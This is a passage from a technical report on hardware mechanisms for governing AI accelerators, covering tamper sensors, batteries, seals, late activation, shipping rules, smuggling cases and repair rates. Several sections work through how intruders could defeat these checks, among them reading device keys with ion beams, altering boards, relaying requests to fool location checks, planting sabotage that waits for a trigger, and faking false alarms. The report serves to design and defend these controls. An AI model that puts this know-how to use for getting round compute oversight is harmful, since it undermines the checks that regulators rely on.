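Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and has a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, a block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. An owner gains nothing by turning the power off, because there is no saved allowance to tamper with. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would occupy about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

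In the main version of this design, the blocks store only the authority's public key, so an intruder who reads the entire chip finds no secret to copy and use to forge licences. But without a secret, a chip can't prove which chip it is. A company with a valid account could presumably submit random numbers from a smuggled accelerator and pass the licences on to it, unless the authority could tell the chips apart some other way.

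### Moving an honest identity

A valid signature shows that the device key exists somewhere, but not that it is still in its original accelerator. If a separate checker contains the key, an intruder may be able to pass the check without reading the key, by unsoldering the checker and mounting it on another board.

Two-way pairing prevents an intruder from using the compute die and its checker separately, because the die will not run without the checker and the checker will not sign without the die. But if the intruder has copied the signing key, any computer can sign with it without enforcing the pairing rule.

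In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose adding a GPU fingerprint to location checks, because someone with physical access could extract the key those checks use. Their prototype re-identified individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but such tests can't establish how often two GPUs among millions would look alike. A useful fingerprint would also have to stay recognisable after years of ageing and a new cooling plate, and be hard for another GPU to imitate.

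Fingerprinting could also make a location check based on response time less precise. An owner might leave a small computer near the verifying server and have it forward each request to the real accelerator, far away. The fingerprint would be genuine, so only the delay would reveal the forwarding. Each millisecond of uncertainty in how long the accelerator takes to produce its fingerprint adds 150 km to its possible distance from the server. An uncertainty of 20 milliseconds would add 3,000 km, enough to stop the check from showing which side of most borders the accelerator is on.

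The register might also detect one identity replying from two places at once, but an intruder can easily avoid this by keeping the original chip off the network.

### Planting a change that waits

An intruder who plants a hidden change wants the device to pass its check and go into service. Petrie and Aarne describe sabotage that a specific signal or a timer could trigger. The malicious circuit does nothing before then, so at power-up the enclosure measurements could be normal and the firmware could have the right signature.

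The check will catch some versions of this attack. If the intruder rewrote firmware in the board's flash, Secure Boot should reject it. If the intruder had to cut through a mesh, the damage may show. An extra component on an unprotected part of the board would avoid both tests. A malicious die added to the package before the factory recorded its reference measurements would also avoid them, because those measurements would already include the die.

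*Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that an untrusted manufacturer could compromise the security die. For packages with parts from several suppliers, it recommends security monitors that are physically separate from the network connecting the dies. Petrie and colleagues suggest using three checkers from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two give, so that one bad checker could not decide the result. This protects only the checking, not the accelerator's own calculations.

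Petrie also proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. The sampled chips can't go into service afterwards, but the method is good for finding a change that affects a whole production run. It would probably miss a single accelerator that someone altered on its way to a particular customer. Guarding against that kind of change requires either better custody or continued monitoring once the accelerator is running.

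### One chip or ten thousand

A successful attack on one accelerator does not necessarily defeat a governance mechanism. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips by adversaries such as a secret project with a billion dollars. For that goal, the work needed to attack each additional chip matters most. The table uses IOActive's times for the RP2350 and an invented figure of one hour for altering a board. IOActive's times may be far too short for an accelerator.

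| Method | Work for the first chip | Work for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Read a key that all chips share | One to two weeks of preparation, then one or two days | The same |
| Read each chip's own key | One to two weeks of preparation, then one or two days | 27 to 55 years on one machine |
| Alter each board to avoid the checker | Unknown preparation, then one hour | About five person-years after preparation |

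Per-device keys make the attack much harder, but a rich adversary could still carry it out. A hundred ion-beam machines could read 10,000 keys in 100 to 200 days. At half a million dollars each, the machines would cost $50 million, a small part of Petrie's hypothetical budget. If reading a key destroys the accelerator, the loss of 10,000 accelerators would be a stronger deterrent than the price of the machines.

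The board alteration is more worrying because five technicians could do the five person-years of work in a year and end up with working accelerators. Pairing and on-die checkers help mainly by forcing the intruder to work on the silicon itself, where each chip takes longer and is easier to ruin.

Petrie's security blocks rely heavily on this. Suppose an intruder has to make 5,000 edits to free one chip, and each edit has a 0.1% chance of ruining it. The chip survives every edit with probability 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so the intruder would ruin roughly 150 accelerators for each one that worked. If better tools reduced the risk to 0.01% per edit, about 61% would survive. The design's strength therefore depends on both the number of blocks and how reliable the editing tools are.

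*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also distinguishes adversaries by their resources instead of calling a mechanism "tamper-proof". According to the paper, signed firmware and similar existing features should in principle deal with companies that want to avoid licence costs. It describes physical attacks by better-equipped adversaries as realistic but "selective rather than industrial", and quotes a RAND report's warning that existing GPU security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Whether attacks stay selective depends on whether someone finds a method that technicians can repeat without an ion beam.

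## Could an accelerator carry its own battery, or be guarded by one outside it?

A battery could let an accelerator's sensors detect an intrusion as it happens, even while the accelerator is off. In the design Petrie and colleagues proposed in their 2024 interim report, a battery keeps the enclosure's tamper sensors running when someone disconnects the outside supply. The battery can be inside the enclosure, or outside it if space is short or someone will need to replace it. If an intruder also cuts the battery's wires, the loss of both supplies triggers the tamper response.

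The battery would also preserve secret keys in protected registers and run a clock. The clock matters for licences that expire after a set time, say three months. Without one, the separate checking chip, which Petrie and colleagues call the secure processor, could count operating cycles instead. They point out that an owner could then save up usage time by leaving the accelerator idle. A battery-backed clock keeps running while the accelerator is in storage, so the licence still expires on time.

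The drawback is that a battery going flat in a warehouse would destroy a working accelerator. When the secure processor in the 2024 design detects tampering or a loss of power, it wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by using charged capacitors to set antifuses throughout the chip. In a running server, the server's own supply would feed the sensors, so a flat battery would do no harm until a technician unplugged the accelerator. The secure processor could measure the battery's voltage while the server runs and warn the operator in time, but a spare in a box could not warn anyone unless it also had a radio.

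Destroying the chip also takes more energy than erasing a key, because antifuses need a burst of current at the moment of failure. The capacitors that supply this burst leak, so the battery would have to keep them charged for the whole off period and trigger the response before it became too weak to do so. In their 2025 version, Petrie and colleagues made destroying the chip optional.

### What could power the alarm?

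The best public example of a small, long-lasting alarm is the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA), an electronic seal for nuclear material developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Hymel's *Energy Harvesting for Increased Safeguards Equipment Battery Life* gives its idle current as about 20 microamperes at 2.5 to 3.6 volts. One of IBM's coin cells can supply close to that current for several years. The table compares ways to power an alarm that draws 20 microamperes.

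| Source | What it supplies | How long it runs the alarm | Size | Soldering and heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium coin cell | 950 mAh, losing up to 1% a year | About five years | 24 mm wide, 7.7 mm thick | Rated to 85°C, so it must be fitted after soldering |
| Thin-film cell | About 0.1 mAh, rechargeable | About five hours | A few millimetres across | Some types survive soldering |
| 470 mF supercapacitor | About 0.17 mAh | 8.6 hours | Roughly coin-sized | Many types don't survive soldering |
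| Betavoltaic source with one curie of tritium | About 1 microampere | Can't run it alone | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Two small solar cells | More than 20 microamperes in a lit room | As long as there is light | 29 square centimetres | Must be outside the enclosure |

The coin-cell figures come from Renata's data sheet, and the supercapacitor and solar figures come from Hymel. The thin-film figures are only typical values for such products.

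The betavoltaic figure is a calculation. A betavoltaic source converts the electrons from radioactive decay into current. One curie of tritium undergoes 3.7 × 10¹⁰ decays a second, each releasing 5,700 electronvolts on average, so its total power is

3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 5,700 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 34 microwatts.

If the device converts a tenth of that, it delivers about 1 microampere at 3 volts. Running the alarm would take around 18 curies, and the device would have to start with more because tritium's output halves every 12.3 years. A betavoltaic source could outlast any coin cell in a warehouse, but every accelerator would then contain radioactive material, which would require licensing and disposal. It seems more plausible for powering a very small key memory than a full set of sensors.

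Supercapacitors and thin-film cells store too little energy to last through shipping. Covering 90 days would take about 250 of Hymel's supercapacitors, even if they lost no charge while idle. But they could cover short gaps in power, such as when a technician changes the main battery.

Hymel found that two solar cells could run the seal in about 250 lux of LED or fluorescent light, roughly half the level of office lighting. But an intruder could turn off the lights or cover the cells, so he concludes that a secure seal must always contain a battery as well. In his design, light charges the supercapacitor, which runs the seal until its charge runs out and the battery takes over. The added solar cells and circuit board cost about $35. Sandia National Laboratories' *Energy Harvesting Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) (Field Test Annual Report)* describes further work to test such seals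 in different lighting at the Savannah River nuclear site.

An accelerator could use the same arrangement, with the server's power supply replacing light, which doesn't reach inside a closed crate. The battery would then supply current only during off periods. If those periods totaled three months over the accelerator's life, the alarm would use about 44 mAh, less than 5% of a coin cell's capacity. A spare that spends years on a shelf would be harder to protect, because its alarm would run on the battery the whole time.

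None of these power sources seems able to guard a bare package for months. The heat of soldering the package to its board would ruin a coin cell, which would also be thicker than most packages. A thin-film cell that survived the soldering would run out within a day. The board is probably the first place a long-lasting battery could go, so the package would need some other protection on its way from the packaging firm to the board assembler.

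### Where should the battery go?

A battery can power sensors around a single chip package, a board, a server tray or a whole crate. This choice determines which parts are still guarded when someone takes the hardware apart.

| Location | Protected while unplugged | When a part comes out | Changing the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The dies and HBM | The package remains protected even off its board | Means opening the package |
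| Board | The package and the components around it | The board remains protected outside the tray | Easy only if the battery is outside the enclosure |
| Tray | Every board in the tray | The tray remains protected outside the rack, but a board taken out of it doesn't | Fairly easy |
| Shipping crate | Everything inside while the crate is closed | Nothing remains protected after unpacking | Easy between trips |

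Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around one model of accelerator. But an intruder who defeats a larger enclosure reaches several accelerators at once. Repairs are also a problem, because an enclosure would ideally never be reopened, for security. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year (an illustrative figure), a sealed tray of four would have about a 19% chance of needing at least one, and a sealed rack of 72 would have more than a 97% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. This is easier when all the accelerators connect through central switches, because one failure disrupts the routing when each accelerator passes data to its neighbours.

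The battery's location also affects who can destroy the hardware. If the battery is outside the enclosure and the tamper response destroys the chip, a warehouse worker could destroy an accelerator by removing a coin cell, and could destroy a whole shelf of them in an afternoon. One of Petrie and colleagues' design requirements is that nobody can maliciously trigger the tamper response on a large scale. An outside battery would fail this requirement unless a lock or a guard protected it. An inside battery would avoid the problem, but when it ran down, someone would have to replace it through a protected opening or scrap the unit.

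### Borrowing seals from nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check that nobody has opened a container since their last visit, even though the party they are inspecting owns the container. Regulators of AI chips would often be in the same position.

The RMSA seal closes a container with a loop of optical fibre. According to *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010), a low-power LED sends coded pulses around the loop to check that it is intact. Short pulses save battery power, and the code should make it hard for an intruder to cut the loop and shine in a substitute signal. The fibre can be up to 50 metres long, so one seal could secure a single crate or a whole row. The batteries last four to five years.

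The seal sends an encrypted radio alert as soon as the fibre breaks, and also reports its condition at regular intervals. According to Schoeneman's *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies*, the seal stores a signed copy of every message, with enough memory for years of normal reports. If a radio message is lost, an inspector can retrieve the copy later and fill the gap in the record, which Schoeneman says would otherwise cast doubt on what happened during that time. An inspector can also hold a reader near the seal, send it a challenge, and check the seal's identity and condition from the reply. A customs officer or warehouse clerk could do the same without opening the crate.

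Opening the seal's own case can erase its cryptographic keys. The user chooses which events trigger erasure, and Schoeneman warns that a choice unsuited to the surroundings may cause the seal to erase its keys too early or not at all. Losing a seal's keys is a much smaller problem than losing an accelerator, because the goods are undamaged, though the user still has to find out what happened to the container.

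A loop seal doesn't protect the crate's walls, though. An intruder can cut through a side panel and repair it without breaking the fibre. The seal also monitors only the crate, so it can't show whether someone tampered with the accelerators before they were packed.

Regular messages use little energy if they are infrequent. *Motion-Coupled Sensing* (2026) measured a small sensor that wakes up, takes a reading and sends it by long-range radio. Each cycle used about 61 millijoules, including 57.5 for transmission. Schoeneman describes two condition reports a day as typical. Sending two with this radio would add about 2% to a 20-microampere alarm's energy use, while reporting every five minutes would use about three times as much energy as the alarm.

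The sensor in *Motion-Coupled Sensing* is designed to draw its energy from the movement of the lid or door it monitors. On a crate, such a sensor could sit in storage for years without a battery and send a message when someone opened the lid. It would report nothing if an intruder came in through the side, and perhaps nothing if they lifted the lid slowly enough, so a coin cell is a safer choice for most shipments.

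A crate needs a bigger battery to send frequent reports over long distances. RFID Journal (2020) describes the ARG-US TRAVELER, a tracking unit for nuclear shipments with a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, an electronic loop seal and a satellite link. In a 2017 demonstration, it made 1,108 satellite transmissions at five-minute intervals over six days on a rail shipment between Baltimore, Maryland, and Pueblo, Colorado. That many transmissions would cover less than four days, so the unit was probably silent for part of the journey. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a tunnel, but the recipient can't assume so. Signed records in the unit's memory, as in the RMSA seal, would fill such gaps.

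A battery-powered tamper alarm can stay armed during air transport. International Air Transport Association rules are fairly lenient about lithium metal cells installed in equipment if each cell contains no more than one gram of lithium. A coin cell of the size IBM uses contains about 0.3 grams. The cells must have passed standard safety tests, and the equipment needs strong packaging and protection against switching on by accident. Small devices such as temperature loggers may stay active during the flight if they can't generate dangerous heat and their radio signals don't interfere with the aircraft. A tamper alarm should be able to qualify in the same way, although the association revises its rules every year, and airlines and countries add their own. Nanothermite, a reactive material that Petrie and Aarne mention as an experimental way to destroy the chip, would probably face much stricter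 rules.

### Sensing a whole enclosure by radio

A mesh has to wrap closely around the hardware, which is difficult for an entire server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* tests an alternative that needs only two antennas inside a metal case. One antenna sends a signal that bounces around the case to the other, so the received signal depends on the position of everything inside. Opening the lid or inserting a tool changes the received signal.

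The system first records the strength of the received signal at many frequencies as a reference. For each frequency, it then compares the current strength, H, with the reference, H₀:

d = 1 − 2·H·H₀ / (H² + H₀²).

If the strength hasn't changed, d is 0. If it has halved, d is 0.2. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The researchers drilled holes in the lid of a working server and had a robot lower a 1-millimetre-thick needle through them to a depth of 40 millimetres. They repeated this for ten days while the processors switched between idling and full load. To reduce false alarms, they first took 300 readings of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Ultra-wideband radio chips, which send very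 short pulses and cost less than $5 each, detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

The 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. In a simpler test box, detection was also poor within about a centimetre of the walls, and the researchers expect the underside of the server's main board to be a weak spot for the same reason. A fine security mesh is far more sensitive than the antennas. But an intruder has to open the server before removing an accelerator's lid, and opening an enclosure's lid changed the signal much more than a needle did.

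The ten-day test provides very little evidence about false alarms. The researchers set the threshold high enough that none of their normal readings would exceed it, which guaranteed that they would find no false alarms. To be 95% confident of no more than one false alarm a year per 1,000 accelerators, an operator would need about 3,000 device-years of testing without a false alarm. The test covered one server for ten days, which is less than 0.03 device-years. The researchers also did not test the server under the cold, humidity, vibration or shocks it would meet in transit.

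Moving parts also cause false alarms. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, studied a desktop computer with a running fan. They used a bandwidth of only 20 megahertz because the original system's 7 gigahertz could conflict with radio regulations. With a threshold set while the fan was off, 83% of normal readings caused a false alarm once the fan was on. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of needle insertions.

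To solve this, the researchers put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. Software can switch each reflector between two states, and the researchers searched for a combination that made the received signal insensitive to the fan. This reduced false alarms to 2.4% of readings, while the system missed 20% of insertions. With a slightly higher threshold, it raised no false alarms in the test and missed 23% of insertions. Secretly changing the reflectors' states also makes it harder for an intruder to hide a tool by transmitting a signal into the case to cancel out its effect.

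Radio sensing could work better while a server is unplugged than during normal operation, because its fans are not moving. The original experiment found that the signal was fairly stable while the server was off but changed sharply when someone plugged it in and started it. A battery-powered sensing system would therefore need one reference signal for the unplugged state and others for normal operation. The system would also need uninterrupted power, because the researchers treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity.

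The battery is probably the biggest obstacle. Imfeld, Cortesi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a Non-Coherent Ultra-Wideband Transceiver for Micropower Sensor Nodes*, measured a low-power ultra-wideband chip that draws at most 6.7 milliwatts when transmitting and 23 milliwatts when receiving. It isn't the chip in the server test and may not provide enough detail about the signal, but it gives an idea of the power involved. One chip sending and another receiving would draw about 30 milliwatts. In the server test, a reading over all frequencies took 0.7 seconds, and the researchers averaged ten readings, so a full check would use about

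0.030 W × 7 s = 0.21 joules.

A coin cell that must last three years can supply about 0.1 milliwatts on average, enough for one check every 33 minutes. An intruder could open the case and disable the alarm between checks. If the cell must last only 60 days, it could power a check a little more often than every two minutes, with a capacitor supplying the short bursts of current. That is still slow compared with a mesh, so a designer might use a simple lid switch to wake the radio, or install a much larger battery, for which a server tray has more room than an accelerator board.

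### What false alarms would cost a fleet

Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators, and each year a false alarm or battery failure sets off the tamper response in 0.1% of them, or 100. In March 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a Blackwell GPU would cost between $30,000 and $40,000. If the response destroys the chip, the company would lose $3.5 million a year at $35,000 per chip.

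The company would lose 0.5% of its fleet over five years, which may be tolerable. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an added cost of 1% to 2% would typically be a significant burden on AI developers, or 5% if regulation required the hardware. If 1% of accelerators tripped each year, the company would lose about 5% over five years, reaching even the higher threshold.

But the losses probably wouldn't be spread evenly. One cold cargo hold or one bad batch of batteries could trip every accelerator in a shipment, and losing 1,000 at once would equal ten years of expected losses. Forgotten spares are another risk. If the company kept 5,000 accelerators in storage and let the batteries run down in 1% of them each year, that would account for 50 of the 100 trips expected each year.

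If the response only erases a replaceable key, the accelerator can be used again once someone inspects it, installs a new device key and updates the public register. At an invented cost of $1,000 per accelerator, including shipping, doing this for 100 accelerators a year would cost $100,000, about 3% of the cost of destroying the chips. The company would also lose the use of each accelerator while it waited. If each wait lasted a month and accelerators lost their value evenly over five years, the delays would cost about another $58,000 a year.

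If keys are replaced after false alarms, an owner who has broken into an accelerator can report a false alarm and ask for a new key. Counting alarms wouldn't expose this. With 100 independent false alarms expected a year, the total would often vary by ten or more by chance, so ten real intrusions could easily go unnoticed. The inspector would have to examine every unit for physical damage and refuse a new key if there was any doubt.

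A designer could combine the two responses by destroying the chip only if the mesh breaks and erasing the key if the battery runs out. Spare accelerators forgotten in a warehouse would then not be destroyed. But an intruder could also avoid the destruction by unplugging the accelerator, removing or draining the battery, and opening the enclosure once the sensors were dead. The key would be gone, but the intruder could remove the governance mechanism and use the chip again.

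## How can shipping, storage and repair be arranged so that an idle chip gives little away?

An accelerator needs less protection in transit if it contains less worth stealing. Its maker could ship it without a credential it needs for normal work. An authority (the chipmaker, a regulator or a body that both trust) would supply the credential once the chip has arrived and passed an inspection. We call this late activation. It works without a battery, but it depends on people who inspect the hardware and keep honest records, which is a problem if the likely intruder is the owner.

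### Activating a chip on arrival

The operating credential could be a licence, a key that decrypts the firmware, or a second signing key in addition to the device key. With a second signing key, activation could go like this:

1. At the factory, the chip generates its device key. The factory enters the public half in a register, with the serial number and reference measurements of the package.
2. The chip travels without an operating key. It can run self-tests and prove its identity, but verifiers accept no other statements from it.
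3. The recipient installs the chip. The authority sends it a random number, which the chip signs together with a hash of its firmware.
4. The authority checks the signature, whether the chip belongs to that shipment, and whether anyone has activated it before.
5. An inspector compares the seals and serial numbers with the factory's list and looks for damage.
6. The chip generates its operating key and signs the public half with the device key. The authority certifies the operating key, and from then on verifiers accept only signatures made with it.

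Nobody can steal the operating key in transit because it doesn't exist until step 6. The weak point is step 3, where the chip proves its identity with a device key that was already inside it during the journey. Someone who copied that key in a warehouse could impersonate the chip.

Late activation makes such a copy harder to use. The copy is useless for signing after activation, so the thief has to use it during activation, for example by intercepting the chip's message in step 6 and substituting their own key. An inspector who plugs trusted equipment directly into the chip can make this difficult. A thief could also use an ordinary computer to activate the stolen identity before the real chip does. When the real chip then requested activation, the authority would see a second request for the same identity and know that something was wrong. But if the thief owns the chip, it may never make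 that request.

A simpler design would send every chip a ready-made credential, encrypted so that only the device key can open it. This is weaker, because a thief with a copy of the device key could record the message and decrypt it later. The safest option is a device key that an intrusion destroys, which again requires the battery or the enclosure PUF.

The benefit also depends on what an unactivated chip can do. If the credential only signs attestations, a stolen chip can still train models. If the compute die needs the credential to run, as with the licensed security blocks that Petrie proposes, the chip is of little use to a thief who can't bypass the lock.

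Activation has to cover later off periods too. If the operating key is in memory that loses its contents without power, the chip needs a new activation after every shutdown. The electronic steps could be automatic, but inspections could not. At ten minutes each, inspecting 100,000 accelerators after a blackout would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight person-years. A practical rule might require an inspection only after a chip has moved, been in for repair, or gone a long time without sending a signed message. The authority would have to track that time, since the chip can't measure how long it was off. A limit of a few hours between messages would leave an attacker little time for laboratory work on the silicon, though perhaps enough for a quick change to the board.

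### Rules for shipping payment hardware

Makers of payment hardware already use most of these steps. The PCI Security Standards Council writes security rules for the card industry. Its *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021) requires an HSM to be authenticated where it first goes into service, using secret information that the manufacturer put inside. The secret must be unique to the device, and nobody may know or be able to predict it. Two people must install it together, so that neither can learn it alone, unless the device uses an authenticated public-key method.

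The PCI Security Standards Council requires a device in transit to be in tamper-evident packaging, to contain a secret that is erased immediately if anyone tries to alter the device, or both. The packaging option matters for accelerators because a device in a sealed bag can comply without a battery to power the erasure. The recipient can then use the device's identity secret to check which device arrived, but must rely on the bag to tell whether anyone opened it. The council also prefers devices with tamper detection. Where that isn't possible, it requires the shipper to know where each device is throughout the journey, in a way that an auditor can check. Each intermediary, such as a reseller, is accountable for the device from when it takes delivery until the next party does.

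The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021), a companion document for companies that process card PINs, comes closest to late activation. In one of the shipping methods it allows, the manufacturer loads a secret called a "transport-protection token" into each device. At the destination, the key-loading equipment checks that the correct token is present and then overwrites it with the first working key.

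An accelerator couldn't overwrite a token stored in fuses, but it could destroy the token by blowing all the remaining fuses, which would leave every bit the same.

The other permitted methods include a trusted courier with secure storage, and trackable packaging that is hard to counterfeit. A company may also inspect and test devices just before loading keys, but only together with another method. Under a note in this rule, access by customs officials counts as unauthorised. That is a strict standard for accelerators, because the recipient would have to inspect the accelerator again even if a customs officer had opened the crate legally.

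On arrival, staff compare the HSM's serial number with an invoice or other list sent separately from the device. Otherwise, someone who swapped the device could also swap the paperwork in the box. Staff then run self-tests, inspect the device and check that nobody has removed its tamper protections. They keep the records for at least a year. HSMs stay in tamper-evident packaging or secure storage until installation, and no one person should be able to swap or alter a device, including a spare.

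These rules would detect a clumsy substitution or a torn bag. They are less effective if the intruder can reseal the bag, or if the two people meant to watch each other collude.

### What transport mode can detect

Thales, whose Luna HSMs appeared earlier, ships the Luna HSM 7 in a locked state. Thales' *Secure Transport Mode* explains how the recipient can check whether anyone changed the device's firmware, settings or keys on the way. When the mode starts, the HSM generates a random 16-character string and a second random value that never leaves the device. It combines both with information about its internal state:

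V = f(R, S, N),

where R is the string that the HSM displays, S is its state, N is the hidden value, and V is a verification string. The notation is a simplification, since Thales doesn't publish the function f. Thales emails R and V to the customer before shipment. When the HSM arrives, the customer enters R, the HSM computes V again from its current state, and the customer compares the new V with the emailed one by eye.

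If someone has changed the firmware, S is different and V should no longer match. A substitute HSM would have the wrong N. But an attacker who has read the emails could build a fake that displays the expected V. Thales acknowledges that its procedure has to prevent an attacker from getting both strings and unobserved access to the HSM, so it tells senders to keep the strings and the device apart until both reach the recipient.

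Transport mode is a logical check, so a drill hole that leaves the firmware and keys unchanged would not change V. Physical evidence of tampering comes from the bag, whose serial number Thales sends in a separate email. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* instructs recipients to check that every listed seal is on the device and that there are no extra ones. Someone could have added an extra seal to hide a hole or to reseal the device after opening it.

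The same scheme could protect an accelerator's board firmware and settings in transit, but it would have to store N while the power is off. An intruder who could read N from unpowered memory could alter the state, calculate what the chip should display, and program it to display that.

Thales also lets the recipient decide what to do about a mismatch. A mismatch can be innocent, because a single failed login by the security officer changes the string, and the recipient can type "proceed" and use the HSM anyway. This is reasonable for a bank protecting its own keys, because the bank bears the loss if it is wrong. But an AI company whose altered accelerator had failed the check would have a strong incentive to type "proceed". In a governance scheme, the chip would have to send V to the authority, and only the authority should be able to release the chip.

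### Packing and inspection

IBM's 4769 proves its identity with a key that its tamper sensors erase, so its shipping instructions mostly cover foam packing and temperature. The transport chapter of IBM's manual states that it does not attempt to address data security. The manual sets a minimum temperature of -34°C for shipping and 1°C for storage. A card can therefore fly in a freezing cargo hold but shouldn't spend the winter in an unheated warehouse. Any late-activation scheme that relies on battery-backed keys would need similar rules for every depot along the route.

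Entrust relies more on visual inspection. Its *Physical Security* tells staff to check that the holographic seal on its network HSM is authentic and intact, that the lid is flush with the case, and that nobody has damaged the vents or tried to push objects through them. Staff may have to take the unit out of its cabinet to see every side. A similar inspection of an accelerator tray might take a few minutes but would show very little about the package under the cooling plate.

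If someone removes the battery from an unplugged nShield Solo XC, one of Entrust's plug-in cards, the card can't respond until mains power returns. It should then erase its unprotected secrets and blink a coded pattern, but if the security processor is too badly damaged to start, the secrets are never erased. Entrust therefore tells customers to watch for the pattern and to destroy the card physically if it doesn't appear. Many accelerator designs would have the same problem, so an accelerator that won't start needs the same caution because it may still hold its keys.

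### Chips in warehouses

New accelerators don't always go straight into use. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that a shortage of powered data-centre space could leave the company with chips it couldn't plug in. Export licensing can also leave chips unsold. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for unsold H20 chips and related purchase commitments, after the US government began to require a licence to export that model to China. These cases don't show how many finished chips were in storage or for how long, but they make it unsafe to assume that a chip will spend only a few weeks between the factory and first use.

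Late activation suits long storage fairly well. An unactivated chip has no operating key to steal and no licence that expires on the shelf, and its owner can wait to activate it until power is available. Someone could still copy its device key or alter its hardware, and longer storage gives them more time to do so. The owner or inspector also has to confirm that the chip is still in the warehouse.

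Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. A hidden tracker can help investigators discover a diversion that doesn't appear in the paperwork, but it reports its own position rather than the chip's, so someone who finds it can leave it in the warehouse and ship the server without it. The tracker also can't show whether anyone opened the package.

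A US criminal case shows how labels can mislead inspectors who rely on them. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that the defendants and others put non-working replicas in warehouses in Southeast Asia so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would think the real servers were still there. Before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. The Justice Department claims that surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling (Fortune,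 2026).

The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 9 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The article still attributes the story of the dummy servers to the indictment. The plea makes that story more credible, but doesn't by itself show that every detail is true or that the other defendants took part.

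Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due to go on trial on 2 November. The third defendant, a sales manager, is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware also says the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

Tom's Hardware mentions two other recent cases, a technology executive arrested in California over $300 million worth of NVIDIA servers and nine people indicted in Taiwan over smuggled B300 GPUs. Jacobs's *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* reports that officials have disrupted operations in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. These are mostly accusations too, and they concern diversion. None of the reports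 describes anyone breaking into a chip, presumably because today's chips contain no governance mechanism that a smuggler would need to defeat.

If the account of the dummy servers is right, the inspectors needed a better test, but not necessarily an elaborate one. They could have picked a few boxes, plugged in the servers and requested a signature on a random number from each. A non-working replica can't produce that signature, and the inspectors would have found that these servers didn't start.

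A more careful smuggler could put a small computer in the box to forward the inspector's request to the real server abroad, although the delay might reveal this, as in a location check. The smuggler could also extract the device keys and put copies in the replicas, but that is much more work than peeling off stickers.

An accelerator is awkward to start in a warehouse because it needs power and cooling. A designer could add a small identity circuit that draws its power from the inspector's reader and identifies the chip while the compute dies stay off. The circuit would have to be inside the package or permanently paired with it. Otherwise, a smuggler could move it to a replica as easily as moving a label.

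Late activation would also have made the alleged scheme less profitable if the servers couldn't compute without a credential. Servers sent to China before activation would have been useless until someone presented them to an inspector at the declared address. Jacobs reports NVIDIA's argument that diverted servers are often short-lived anyway because they get no official support or updates, but an activated server can still train models for some time without support.

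### How many accelerators go in for repair?

Repairs are a bigger problem than a single delivery because they keep happening, and they give people a good reason to take hardware apart. Operators rarely publish how many accelerators they remove. A useful historical baseline is Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their HBM. If these 220 faults were typical, the yearly rate per GPU would be

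220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%.

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would then have about 9,100 such faults a year, or 25 a day. The number of accelerators removed could be higher or lower, because a restart may clear some of the faults, new hardware often fails more in its first months, and newer models may be more or less reliable than the H100. The table therefore covers a range. The last column assumes that each repair takes 30 days.

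| Accelerators removed each year | Removals a year in a fleet of 100,000 | Removals a day | Away for repair at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 | 82 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 8 | 247 |
| 9% | 9,000 | 25 | 740 |

Even the lowest rate gives ten times as many removals as the 100 false tamper alarms a year assumed earlier for a fleet of this size. More accelerators are also exposed than are faulty. If four accelerators share a tray, a technician who pulls the tray to reach one turns off and handles all four, so 9,000 removals a year could cause up to 36,000 exposures.

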